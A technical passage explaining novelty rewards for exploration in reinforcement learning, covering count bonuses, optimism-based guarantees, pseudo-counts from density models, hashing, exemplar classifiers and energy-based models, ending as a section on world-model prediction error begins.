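# Novelty Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: Density Models, Prediction Error and Diverse Behaviour

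## What is a novelty reward and what problem does it address?

A novelty reward is an extra reward that a training system gives an agent for reaching situations, or trying actions, that are unlike its past experience. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. Many tasks give a reward only after a long run of correct actions, and an agent that has never received one has nothing to learn from. A novelty reward gives the agent feedback before it first earns the task's own reward. Researchers have worked on the idea since about 1990 and have applied it to video games, simulated robots and, more recently, language models.

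### States, actions and return

At each time step, the agent is in a state, such as a position on a board or a picture on a screen, and takes an action. The environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions. A state and the action taken there form a state-action pair, written (s, a). If the probability of each next state and reward depends only on the current pair, the process is a Markov decision process, which most of the theory assumes.

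The extrinsic reward, or task reward, is the reward that comes from the task itself, such as points in a game or 1 for reaching a goal. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes it as a function that an expert supplies for one particular task.

Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

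return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the current return when γ = 0.99, but less than 0.00003 when γ = 0.9. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state, and learning consists largely of using the rewards received to improve estimates of these values.

### Why random action rarely finds a distant reward

The most common way to make an agent try new things is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but, with some small probability, takes a random one. This works poorly in a corridor where the only reward, worth 1, is at the far end, N steps from the entrance. At each step the agent can go forward or turn back, and turning back returns it to the entrance. Until it first reaches the reward, the agent has no reason to prefer either action,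 so in effect it chooses each with probability 1/2. Its chance of reaching the end on one attempt is therefore (1/2)^N. That is 1 in 1,024 for a corridor of 10 steps and about one in a million for 20 steps. For 50 steps, the expected number of attempts is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of this example called deep-sea exploration. A boat starts at the top left of an N × N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. Every move towards the chest carries a penalty of 0.01/N. An agent that always takes the best-looking action never goes there, because the chest is worth zero on average and moving towards it is penalised. Random deviations eventually get it there, but the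 number of attempts needed grows as 2^N. The paper gives a figure of over a quintillion attempts for 50 steps, though 2⁵⁰ is closer to a quadrillion. Whitehead had already proved in 1991 that an epsilon-greedy learner can need a number of observations exponential in the distance to the goal, as *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) recounts.

These numbers arise because one wrong step throws away all the progress before it, not from distance alone. If turning back moved the agent only one cell, a coin-tossing agent would reach the end of the 50-step corridor after 2,550 steps on average, since the time then grows roughly with the square of the length. In many practical tasks, a wrong step likewise loses little progress, or the agent receives small rewards along the way. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues,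 2022) examines why simple random exploration often works, and is often practitioners' first choice, even though it takes exponentially long in the worst case. The paper argues that it works when a better policy lies close to the current one, so that a few random deviations are enough to reveal it. When the better policy requires many deviations in a row, exploration again takes exponentially long. With four actions and a 10 per cent chance of acting at random, the chance of ten particular deviations in succession is about 10⁻¹⁶.

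*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) compares epsilon-greedy with a method built around exploration on a chain of states. When the only reward was at the end, the number of steps epsilon-greedy needed grew exponentially with the chain's length, while the number the other method needed grew linearly. But when every state short of the goal carried a 1-point penalty, epsilon-greedy did about as well as the other method, presumably because each penalty made the visited states look worse than the ones ahead. The argument for novelty rewards therefore depends on rewards being sparse, meaning that they arrive only after a long and specific sequence of actions.

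The designer could instead add hints by hand, such as a small reward for each step closer to the goal, but these need expert knowledge and often produce unexpected errors (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019, *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*). In a maze they can also be circular, because rewarding progress along the shortest path requires working out that path first.

### The total reward

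A novelty bonus needs no such knowledge of the task. The training system computes it from the agent's own experience and adds it to whatever the task pays:

r = r_ext + β · r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward and r_int is the intrinsic reward, which the system computes from the agent's experience. A novelty bonus is an intrinsic reward that is larger for less familiar states, state-action pairs or outputs. The weight β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic reward, and choosing it is a separate problem. When β = 0, the formula gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Some papers write λ for the weight, and Aubret and colleagues multiply the extrinsic reward by β instead.

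The extrinsic reward is usually defined as a fixed function, so an agent receives the same reward on its tenth visit to a goal as on its first. A novelty bonus, by contrast, depends on the agent's history and shrinks as the agent repeats itself. The agent's own behaviour therefore keeps changing the reward it is learning to maximise, which is one reason these methods can be awkward to train.

### The count bonus

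The simplest measure of novelty is N(s, a), the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The bonus is 1/√N(s, a). Suppose an agent stands at a junction where all three exits lead straight back to the junction, and β is 0.5.

| Action at the junction | Visits N | Bonus 1/√N | Average task reward so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Right | 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
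| Straight on | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

With task reward alone, the agent would always go left. With the bonus, it goes straight ahead. If it gets no reward there, the count rises to 2 and the total falls to 0.354, which is still slightly higher than the total for left, so the agent goes straight ahead again. After a third failure, the total is 0.289 and the agent goes back to the left exit. It will keep choosing left because the total for left can never drop below 0.30.

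That may be a mistake. An exit that gives a reward of 1 on half of all tries is better than the left one, but there is a one in eight chance that three tries in a row will give nothing. A larger β would have kept the agent trying for longer. We can work out mathematically how large the bonus must be to make such mistakes unlikely, at least for small problems.

### Optimism and what it guarantees

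The argument rests on a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the agent sets its estimate of each action's value at the top of the range the evidence still allows, then acts on those estimates. If an optimistic estimate is right, the agent has found a good action. If it is wrong, trying the action provides data that lower the estimate. An estimate that is too pessimistic doesn't get corrected this way, because the agent avoids the action and never collects the evidence against it.

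The bonus shrinks as 1/√N because the statistical error in an average reward shrinks at the same rate. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average of 100 samples lies within about 0.14 of the true mean with 95 per cent confidence, and the average of 400 samples within about 0.07. A bonus that shrinks faster can become negligible while the estimate is still far from the true mean. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus falling as fast as 1/N can support the kind of guarantee described below.

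Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, turned this into an algorithm, MBIE-EB. It keeps a table of visit counts, average rewards R̂ and observed transition frequencies T̂, and before each action it solves

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√N(s, a)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s. Because Q appears on both sides, the bonus for a distant untried action adds to the estimated value of every step that leads towards it. The junction example left this out, and in the deep-sea grid it decides the matter. An agent that considers only what the very next action will teach it has no reason to keep paying for moves to the right once it has learned which action is which. One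 that assumes treasure until it sees otherwise keeps going, works out at least one more cell of the route on each attempt, and, as Osband and colleagues show, learns the best policy within N attempts instead of about 2^N.

The guarantee for MBIE-EB concerns the number of steps on which the agent's policy falls short of the best possible one by more than a tolerance ε. For a suitable β, and with a probability as near 1 as one likes, that number is at most of the order of

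|S|² |A| / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁶)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, leaving out constants and logarithms. The proof calls a pair "known" once the agent has tried it often enough for accurate estimates. At any moment, either the current plan has a fair chance of soon running into an unknown pair, or it does not. If it does, the agent gains data, and this can happen only so often before every pair is known. If it does not, the plan stays among known pairs, so its estimated value is close to its true value; and since optimistic estimates are at least as high as the value of the best policy, the plan must be nearly as good as the best. The bound does not say when the poor steps will fall, since an agent may come upon a new region late and has to learn it then.

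This guarantee is weak in practice. For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to 4 × 10¹³ steps. Strehl and Littman call it the best bound they could prove. The best lower limit they knew of gives only 40,000 steps for the same problem, so the true number could lie almost anywhere between the two. The bound matters because it is polynomial in the number of states, whereas random exploration can take exponentially many steps. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) notes that later algorithms have better guarantees. The method is still in use, and *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends it to problems in which the agent cannot always observe its reward.

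### When almost every observation is new

All of this requires a table with a row for every state-action pair and an agent that returns to the same rows. Neither condition holds when the agent sees a screen or a camera image. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, Bellemare and colleagues ran a simple policy that got the chicken across 1,285 times. A person would call the crossing a familiar event, but the cars were in different positions each time, so a table of exact screens would treat most of the crossings as separate states, each seen once or never.

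In such problems the count is nearly always zero. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that all unvisited states have the same count and therefore get the same bonus, whether they differ from past experience by one pixel or completely. The guarantee does not help here, because it assumes that the agent can visit every entry in the table.

Such an agent needs a measure of familiarity that carries over from one observation to similar ones. Researchers have grouped states into coarser categories and counted those, trained density models (which estimate how probable an observation is, given past experience) and converted the probabilities into pseudo-counts, and trained networks to predict something about each observation, treating a large error as a sign of unfamiliarity. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization* (2018) describes N in this setting as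 an approximation and β as a number that researchers tune for each task. The bonus keeps its theoretical form but loses the proof, and it now depends on which observations the model treats as alike. Osband and colleagues object that such bonuses work well only when the model's measure of similarity happens to suit the task, and the model does not learn that measure from the task.

### What is new, and what more data can settle

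A state, a state-action pair or a transition can be novel to an agent. A room with a statue in it is a novel state on the agent's first visit. After a hundred visits the room is familiar, but pushing the statue may still be a novel state-action pair if the agent has never tried it. If the statue stays put for fifty pushes and slides aside on the fifty-first, the state-action pair is familiar but the transition (the state, the action and the resulting state together) is new.

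What a bonus can reward depends on whether it scores states, state-action pairs or transitions. MBIE-EB counts state-action pairs. In their Atari experiments, Bellemare and colleagues scored only the state, so the agent received no bonus for trying a new action unless it led to an unfamiliar state. A density model of single observations does not capture their order. Scoring transitions requires a forward model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

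Bonuses based on prediction require a second distinction, between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or 0, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The agent's estimate of the average reward is poor at first but improves with more tosses, so this uncertainty is reducible, or "epistemic". After 10,000 tosses the estimate is typically within half a percentage point of the true average, but the next toss is still as unpredictable as the first. This remaining uncertainty is irreducible, or "aleatoric". A count bonus tracks the reducible uncertainty and has fallen to 0.01 by then. A bonus equal to the squared error of the best possible prediction is 0.25 on every toss, so it would keep rewarding the agent for tossing the coin.

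### Where the idea came from

Psychologists had the idea before computer scientists did. In *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, Barto, Singh and Chentanez trace it to White and Berlyne. White's 1959 review collected evidence that animals explore even when no food, water or safety is at stake. Berlyne named novelty and surprise among the causes. He also thought that novelty is most pleasing when moderate and becomes unpleasant when extreme, which the formulas above do not account for.

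In reinforcement learning, the idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), which describes a scheme that Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990. The scheme trains a model to predict what the environment will do and rewards the agent in proportion to the model's errors. As the model improves on some part of the world, the reward there shrinks and the agent moves on. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber identified the coin-toss problem in his own proposal. In a partly random environment, the agent would settle on whatever is inherently unpredictable. He therefore rewarded improvement in the model's reliability instead of error. He tested this in an artificial world of 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random, and the model's error on the predictable reactions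 fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The paper already adds the curiosity term to the external reward, in effect with β = 1. Around the same time, Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ gave a bonus to individual state-action pairs. Sutton tested it on two small mazes, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

A separate line of research began in evolutionary computation, where a program breeds a population of candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, argued that the score can mislead the search. In a maze, a dead end may lie closer to the exit than any point on the true route, and selection for closeness then fills the population with candidates stuck there. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and scores each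 candidate by the average distance between its behaviour and the k most similar behaviours in an archive of past ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, report that this clearly outperformed selection for the objective in maze navigation and in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Novelty search scores what a candidate does over its whole lifetime, whereas a count bonus scores single steps of one agent. An agent can visit many states without learning a second way to solve its task, so success by one measure does not imply success by the other.

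### Two common test environments

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari 2600 game in which the player guides an explorer through an underground maze. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps. The player scores only for events such as picking up an object or getting through a door, and to reach even the first key the explorer has to climb down ladders, cross a gap by rope and jump over a rolling skull. The explorer loses a life in a bad fall, so the game resembles the corridor in which a wrong step undoes earlier progress. The agent usually sees only the screen, so it can't use a simple table of counts.

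MiniGrid is a collection of small, fast grid worlds made of rooms, walls, keys and locked doors. A typical task is to find a key, open a door and reach a marked square, with a reward only at the end. By default, the agent sees only the seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it. Many of the tasks generate a new layout for every episode (one attempt from start to finish), so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route. The worlds are small enough for researchers to keep exact visit counts and compare them with a learned measure of novelty, which is not possible with the screens of Montezuma's Revenge.

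## How do density and energy-based models measure novelty?

When an agent sees only screen images, a density model can replace the table of visit counts. The training system fits the model to the images seen so far, and the model assigns a probability ρ(x) to any image x. Because the model generalises, a familiar room in Montezuma's Revenge with the skull in a new place should get a far higher probability than a room the agent has never entered.

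The probability alone does not determine how novel the picture is. A probability of 1/100 could mean that the agent has seen the picture once in 100 steps or 100 times in 10,000. The bonus 1/√N is ten times larger in the first case.

### From a probability to a count

Bellemare and colleagues get the missing information by training the model on x one more time and measuring how far its probability moves. With little data behind it, the probability jumps. With a lot, it hardly changes. Write ρ for the probability before this update and ρ′ for the probability after it, and suppose both behave like frequencies in a table where x has come up N̂ times out of n̂:

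ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Putting this into the second gives ρ′(N̂/ρ + 1) = N̂ + 1, and solving for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

This fraction is the pseudo-count, N̂. If ρ = 1/100 and ρ′ = 2/101, its numerator and denominator are both 99/10,100, so N̂ is 1, as it should be for something seen once in 100 steps. If ρ stays the same but ρ′ is only 101/10,001, N̂ is 100.

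A pseudo-count includes the model's starting assumptions as if they were experience. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a predictor that starts with one imaginary sighting of each of four possible observations, so an observation actually seen N times has a pseudo-count of exactly N + 1.

The formula only makes sense if training on x raises the probability of x. If the probability falls, the pseudo-count is negative and has no real square root. If it stays the same, the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus is zero. The pseudo-count also depends on the size of the update. If a model moves its probabilities a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new observation, then ρ′ = ρ + α(1 − ρ), and the formula reduces to N̂ = ρ(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.001, a picture that makes up 1 per cent of the agent's experience has a pseudo-count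 of about 10, whether the agent has seen it a thousand times or a million, so the bonus never fades to zero. For N̂ to grow in proportion to real visits, α has to shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, as it does in a table of frequencies.

Bellemare and colleagues give the agent a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. This is 0.5 for something entirely new and about 0.05 once the pseudo-count reaches 1. A simpler reward would skip the count and use log ρ′ − log ρ, which they call the prediction gain. However, they prove that, for a broad class of models, the prediction gain is never more than 1/N̂, and Kolter and Ng proved that a bonus shrinking that fast explores too little.

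### Context trees and PixelCNN

Their density model used context-tree switching (CTS), a prediction method closely related to data compression. It predicts each pixel from an L-shaped group of neighbouring pixels and multiplies these predictions to get the probability of the whole frame. The frames were 42 by 42 pixels with eight shades of grey.

In a test on the Atari game Freeway, the policy alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up the screen for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with real crossings. It also rose a little while the chicken waited at the start, because the two screens look similar. However, the pseudo-counts for waiting and crossing were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between them was wrong. Pseudo-counts are therefore more reliable for ranking states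 by novelty than for estimating how often they occurred, and the weight β has to compensate for their scale.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues also added the bonus to a different learning algorithm, A3C, and ran it on 60 games. A3C failed to beat random play by at least 50 per cent on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it.

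Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, replaced CTS with a small version of PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from those above it and to its left. PixelCNN is a better model of images, but it violates both conditions on the pseudo-count. Gradient training sometimes overshoots and lowers the probability of the frame it has just used, and the network trained best with a constant learning rate. The researchers set negative prediction gains to zero and scaled down the rest:

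N̂ = 1 / (exp(0.1 · PG / √n) − 1)

Here PG is the prediction gain and n is the number of updates so far. A prediction gain of 1 gives a pseudo-count of about 100 at n = 100 and about 10,000 at n = 1,000,000. Much of the bonus's decline therefore comes from a schedule that the researchers picked by trial, regardless of what the model has learned. Even so, the PixelCNN bonus led to a higher best score than the CTS bonus on 52 of 57 games.

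These scores also depend on a change to the learning rule. Ordinary Q-learning passes a reward back only one step per update, so a bonus may have faded by the time it affects earlier states. Both studies therefore mixed the total reward that the agent went on to collect into each update. Ostrovski and colleagues found that this greatly helped exploration in the games with the sparsest rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge.

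### Hashing

Sorting states into groups and counting visits to each group takes less computation. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) multiplied each state by a fixed random matrix with k rows and kept only the signs of the k results. The string of signs is the state's hash code, and the bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of times that code has occurred. Each sign records which side of a random plane the state lies on, so states pointing in similar directions tend to share a code. For two states 18 degrees apart, each sign matches with probability 0.9, so the whole code matches with probability 0.19 if k is 16 and 0.03 if k is 32. A large k brings back the original problem of every screen being unique, while a small k groups together states that the agent needs to tell apart for the task.

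Raw pixels are a poor basis for such codes because two screens can differ in many pixels but show the same situation. Tang and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it, and hashed that code. If the network keeps learning, an old screen can get a new code and lose its count, so they slowed the training or cut the code to very few bits.

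On the game Frostbite, learned codes raised the average score from 2,869 to 5,214, while an agent with pseudo-counts scored 1,450. On Montezuma's Revenge, learned codes scored 75, hand-designed image features scored 238, and the pseudo-count agent scored 3,439. The agents used different learning algorithms, so the comparison is rough. Tang and colleagues also tried counting state-action pairs instead of states and saw no significant gain, possibly because the policy was random enough to try most actions in a new state anyway. As they point out, dividing a code's count by the total number of steps gives a probability, which makes a hash table a crude density model. Researchers still use hashed counts, and *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes one as its example of a bonus for unfamiliar states.

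### Exemplar classifiers

Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine (2017), in *EX2*, estimate a density without modelling pictures at all. To score a state x, they train a classifier to tell copies of x from states drawn from the agent's history, in equal numbers. If x never occurs in the history, the classifier's output D for x can reach 1. If x is common there, many of the historical examples are identical to x, and the best achievable output is lower. For separate, countable states it is D = 1/(1 + P(x)), where P(x) is the share of the history that x makes up, so

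P(x) = (1 − D) / D

An output of 0.99 means that x makes up about 1 per cent of past experience, and an output of 0.8 means 25 per cent.

With camera images, a powerful network can tell almost any two pictures apart, so everything looks new. Fu and colleagues prevent this by compressing each picture and adding noise to the compressed version, which makes similar states harder to tell apart. They also use one network that takes x as an input, so they don't have to train a new classifier for every state. The bonus is −log P(x). The table below shows their average scores, with the same learning algorithm in every column.

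| Task | No bonus | Hashing | EX2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.5 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 5,214 | 4,901 |
| Venture | 121 | 445 | 900 |
| Simulated swimmer gathering objects | 0 | 0.258 | 0.240 |
| Simulated cheetah, sparse reward | 0 | 0.5 | 173.2 |
| First-person maze in the game Doom | 0.250 | 0.331 | 0.788 |

On image-based tasks, EX2 beats hashing most clearly in the Doom maze, where the view is three-dimensional and changes whenever the agent turns. The cheetah result is less reliable than it looks, because a second version of EX2, which shares one classifier among several states, scored only 3.56 on that task.

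### Distance to stored states

An agent can also estimate density from the distance between a new state and stored ones. If the k-th nearest of n stored states lies at distance r, the density around the new state is roughly proportional to k/(n·r^d), where d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, doubling r cuts the estimated density to a quarter. Novelty search scores behaviours by much the same distance. The drawback is the amount of computation. Aubret and colleagues note that, in one such method, the agent has to compare each observation with every state in memory.

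In *Density-Based Bonuses on Learned Representations for Reward-Free Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Domingues, Tallec and colleagues (2021) avoid that computation by training a network to predict the result of the comparison. They turn the agent's history into a vector x, score the similarity of two vectors as 1/(1 + squared distance), and treat the average similarity to past vectors as a density p. The reward is an estimate of 1/p. The theory covers state-action pairs, but the similarity score in the experiments ignores the action. In two grid worlds, the method found at least as many states as random network distillation, a bonus based on prediction error. It found more in two versions of Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm. Each result is an average of only four runs.

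A reward of 1/p for a pair grows over time if the agent stops trying that pair. The reward equals T/n for a pair tried n times in T steps, so if the agent has tried a pair ten times, its reward rises from 100 to 1,000 as T goes from 1,000 to 10,000. Domingues and colleagues warn that rewards that shift like this need care when a neural network has to learn from them. Dividing the reward by T removes the growth.

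### Energy in place of probability

For an energy-based model, nobody needs to make the probabilities add up to 1. The model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each state-action pair one number, its energy E(s, a), and the energy defines a probability:

p(s, a) = exp(−E(s, a)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible pairs. For Atari frames of 42 by 42 pixels and eight shades, that sum has about 10¹⁵⁹³ terms for every action, so computing it is out of the question. A novelty bonus seems not to need it, however. Taking logarithms gives

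−log p(s, a) = E(s, a) + log Z

and since log Z is the same for every pair, ranking pairs by energy ranks them by improbability. Suppose only three pairs exist, with energies 1, 2 and 5. Then Z = 0.510 and log Z = −0.673.

| Pair | Energy E | exp(−E) | Probability p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.368 | 0.721 | 0.327 |
| B | 2 | 0.135 | 0.265 | 1.327 |
| C | 5 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 4.327 |

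Pair C's bonus is 4 higher than pair A's whether the bonus is E or −log p, which means that C is about 55 times less likely than A.

A −log p bonus measures how rare a pair is, not how little the agent knows about it. If an agent visits 1,000 pairs equally often, −log p is 6.9 for each pair after both ten thousand and ten million steps, while the count bonus falls from 0.32 to 0.01. An agent rewarded with −log p always has a reason to spread its visits more evenly, even when it has nothing left to learn.

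Contrastive training is a common way to fit the energies. It lowers the energy of pairs that the agent has really met and raises the energy of pairs sampled from the model itself, by minimising

(average energy of real pairs) − (average energy of sampled pairs)

Suppose the three pairs make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the agent's experience. The model gives A too high a probability, so a training step raises A's energy by 0.221 times the step size. It lowers B's energy by 0.035 times the step size and C's by 0.187 times. On average, training stops changing the energies once the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

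### The offset problem

Those three changes add up to zero because the probabilities depend only on the differences between energies. Adding 10 to every energy in the table divides each exp(−E), and therefore Z, by the same number, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Contrastive training therefore doesn't determine whether the energies are 1, 2 and 5 or 11, 12 and 15. But if energy is the bonus, the shift gives the agent an extra 10β at every step.

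The offset doesn't affect which policy is best when all episodes have the same length, because every policy receives the same extra amount. It can affect this when the agent's actions can end an episode. For example, with β = 0.1, the offset adds 1 per step. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the offset is the only other reward. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal on the tenth step has a return of about 10.5, while one that wanders for 100 steps without reaching it has a return of about 63, so the agent learns to avoid the goal.

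With an offset of −10, each step gives a reward of −1. Reaching the goal on the tenth step gives a return of about −8.6, while entering a trap that ends the episode on the second step gives about −2, so the agent learns to head for the trap. Neither behaviour is a response to novelty.

Fu and colleagues, whose −log P bonus has the same issue, argue that the baselines in common learning algorithms absorb such constants. A baseline is an estimate of the expected return that the algorithm subtracts from the actual return to reduce noise. Subtracting it does not change which policy has the highest expected return, so the argument holds when episodes have a fixed length but not when the agent controls the length. A true density does not solve the problem in continuous spaces either, because the offset then depends on the units. Measuring a position on a floor in centimetres instead of metres raises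 −log p by 9.2 everywhere.

The offset can also drift. A neural network computes all its energies with the same weights, so they can rise or fall together during training, which would affect the learning algorithm like a change in the task. Adding the squares of the energies to the training loss, as Du, Lin and Mordatch do in the study described below, holds the energies near zero but doesn't fix log Z at a known value. Subtracting the average energy of recent experience removes a shared offset more directly. Familiar pairs then earn a negative reward, so an agent stuck in familiar surroundings may still gain by ending the episode.

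### Why energies of actions do not compare across states

Many energy-based models in control describe actions given a state, p(a | s), rather than state-action pairs. Each state then has its own normalising sum Z(s), so adding a constant to all of a state's energies does not change its probabilities. If the two actions in one room have energies 1 and 2, and the two actions in another have energies 11 and 12, the model gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 in both rooms. If energy were used as a novelty bonus, the actions in the second room would look far more novel only because of the added constant.

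In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) study a diffusion model that learns from expert demonstrations. The model generates samples by removing noise step by step, which only requires learning how the log-probability changes as the action changes. Adding up those changes gives the energy up to an unknown term c(s), which depends on the state. They prove that, under their assumptions, the energies rank the actions within a state correctly, but a comparison between two states includes the unknown difference c(s) − c(s′). Such an offset can change which policy is best, except in special cases, so they subtract an average for each state before using the energy as a reward.

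That repair suits imitation. For novelty, it removes half of what matters, because

−log p(s, a) = −log p(s) − log p(a | s)

and the term for the state has gone. An agent that enters a room for the first time and has no preference between two actions gets −log p(a | s) = 0.69, the same as in the room where it has spent its whole life. An energy bonus for novel state-action pairs needs a model of the pairs themselves, or a separate density for the states.

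### When unseen pairs have low energy

Everything so far assumes that the model gives high energy to pairs the agent has never tried. Contrastive training guarantees this only if the sampler finds the unvisited regions that have low energy by accident, so that training can raise it. A perfect sampler would find them, but practical samplers search near their starting points. A region that neither the agent nor the sampler reaches has no direct influence on training, so its energy is whatever the network happens to output there.

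Du, Lin and Mordatch (2019) observed this in *Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*. Their model assigns an energy to each transition between states, and a planner searches for low-energy routes. The agent follows a plan until the states it reaches differ from the planned ones. Training then lowers the energy of the real transitions and raises the energy of the planned ones up to that point. The model is therefore not trained on transitions in distant parts of the environment, and their energies fluctuate. In a maze, the model first gave low energy to an unexplored upper corner, and later to an unexplored lower one.

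The planner sought low energy, so it sent the agent to each of these places in turn. The agent gathered data there, training corrected the energies, and the planner sent it to the next place where the energy was low by accident. The agent explored the whole maze in the time a randomly acting agent took to explore one hallway. With a simulated robot arm, random action needed more than 200,000 steps, over 100 times as many as the energy-guided agent, to reach the same number of positions.

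So the agent explored well by seeking low energy, whereas a novelty bonus would reward high energy. Such a bonus would have been smallest at those two corners when they were most worth visiting. Du and colleagues compared their method's exploration only with random action, so their results don't show how it would compare with a count bonus.

Normalised models have a similar fault. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that several kinds of image model, including PixelCNN, gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to pictures of animals and vehicles like those they had been trained on. A bonus of −log p would therefore be smaller for the house numbers, even though they were less familiar. Pseudo-counts may suffer less because they depend on how much the probability changes after an update as well as on its level, but the change is not guaranteed to be large for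 every unfamiliar picture.

*Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem in a different setting, where a trained "teacher" policy advises a new one only in states familiar to the teacher. The method identifies these states using an energy computed from the teacher's network. Because unfamiliar states can get scores that overlap with those of familiar ones, the paper proposes collecting examples of unfamiliar states and training the network to keep a margin between the two groups. Random samples from the whole observation space worked about as well for this as states from random play in the new task. This approach is harder to use for a novelty bonus, since the set of unfamiliar states shrinks as the agent explores, and the examples would have to change with it.

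### Energy as a penalty

Energy can also be used to reward things other than novelty. Ji and colleagues reward low energy because, in their model, it marks what an expert would do. *Surprise Minimizing Multi-Agent Learning with Energy-based Models* (Suri, Shi and colleagues, 2022) penalizes surprise in teams of agents. The method estimates how surprising each agent's situation is, combines the estimates as the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and trains the team to keep the result low. The paper's motivating example is a self-driving car in fast traffic, where a sudden change may leave no time to brake.

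Rewarding surprise makes sense when an agent has never found a reward and needs new experience. Penalizing surprise makes more sense when the agent already performs well and may only do worse by departing from what is familiar.

### Direct evidence from 2025 and 2026

There is very little direct evidence that energy works as a novelty bonus. Neither Du and colleagues nor the closest studies from 2025 and 2026 train an energy model on an agent's state-action pairs, reward the agent for high energy, and compare the result with a count bonus. The argument for such a bonus relies on the formula −log p = E + log Z and on results from related problems.

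The nearest diffusion-based work concerns generators of images or molecules, not agents in an environment. *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a diffusion model with −log p as the reward, where p is the model's own density before fine-tuning. The model learns to produce outputs it used to produce rarely, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model keeps them realistic. The method never calculates p, because fine-tuning needs only the direction in which −log p rises fastest, which a diffusion model already supplies. The offset doesn't affect this direction because it is constant. An agent in a game can't easily use this method, because its learning algorithm usually needs the reward as a number and has no formula for how the next screen depends on the agent's action.

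*VANDERER* (2026) uses a diffusion model to propose movements for an agent that sees through a single camera, and a curiosity score to steer those proposals towards unexplored places.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) comes closest to an energy bonus for an agent. It trains two networks contrastively, one to represent a state-action pair and the other to represent the states that follow later, so that the distance between the two representations acts like an energy. The agent receives a larger reward for a pair when this distance is large. The reward deliberately omits the normalising term, which differs from pair to pair. The paper approximates this term as the log-density of the current state in past experience, so adding it would reward the agent for staying where it has already been.

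## How does the error of a learned world model become a reward?

A density model scores how familiar an observation is. A forward model can supply a bonus without a separate estimate of familiarity, because its predictions tend to be worse where it has had little data. In state s, the agent takes action a and reaches state s′. The forward model f computes a guess at the next state from s and a, and the bonus is the squared error of that guess:

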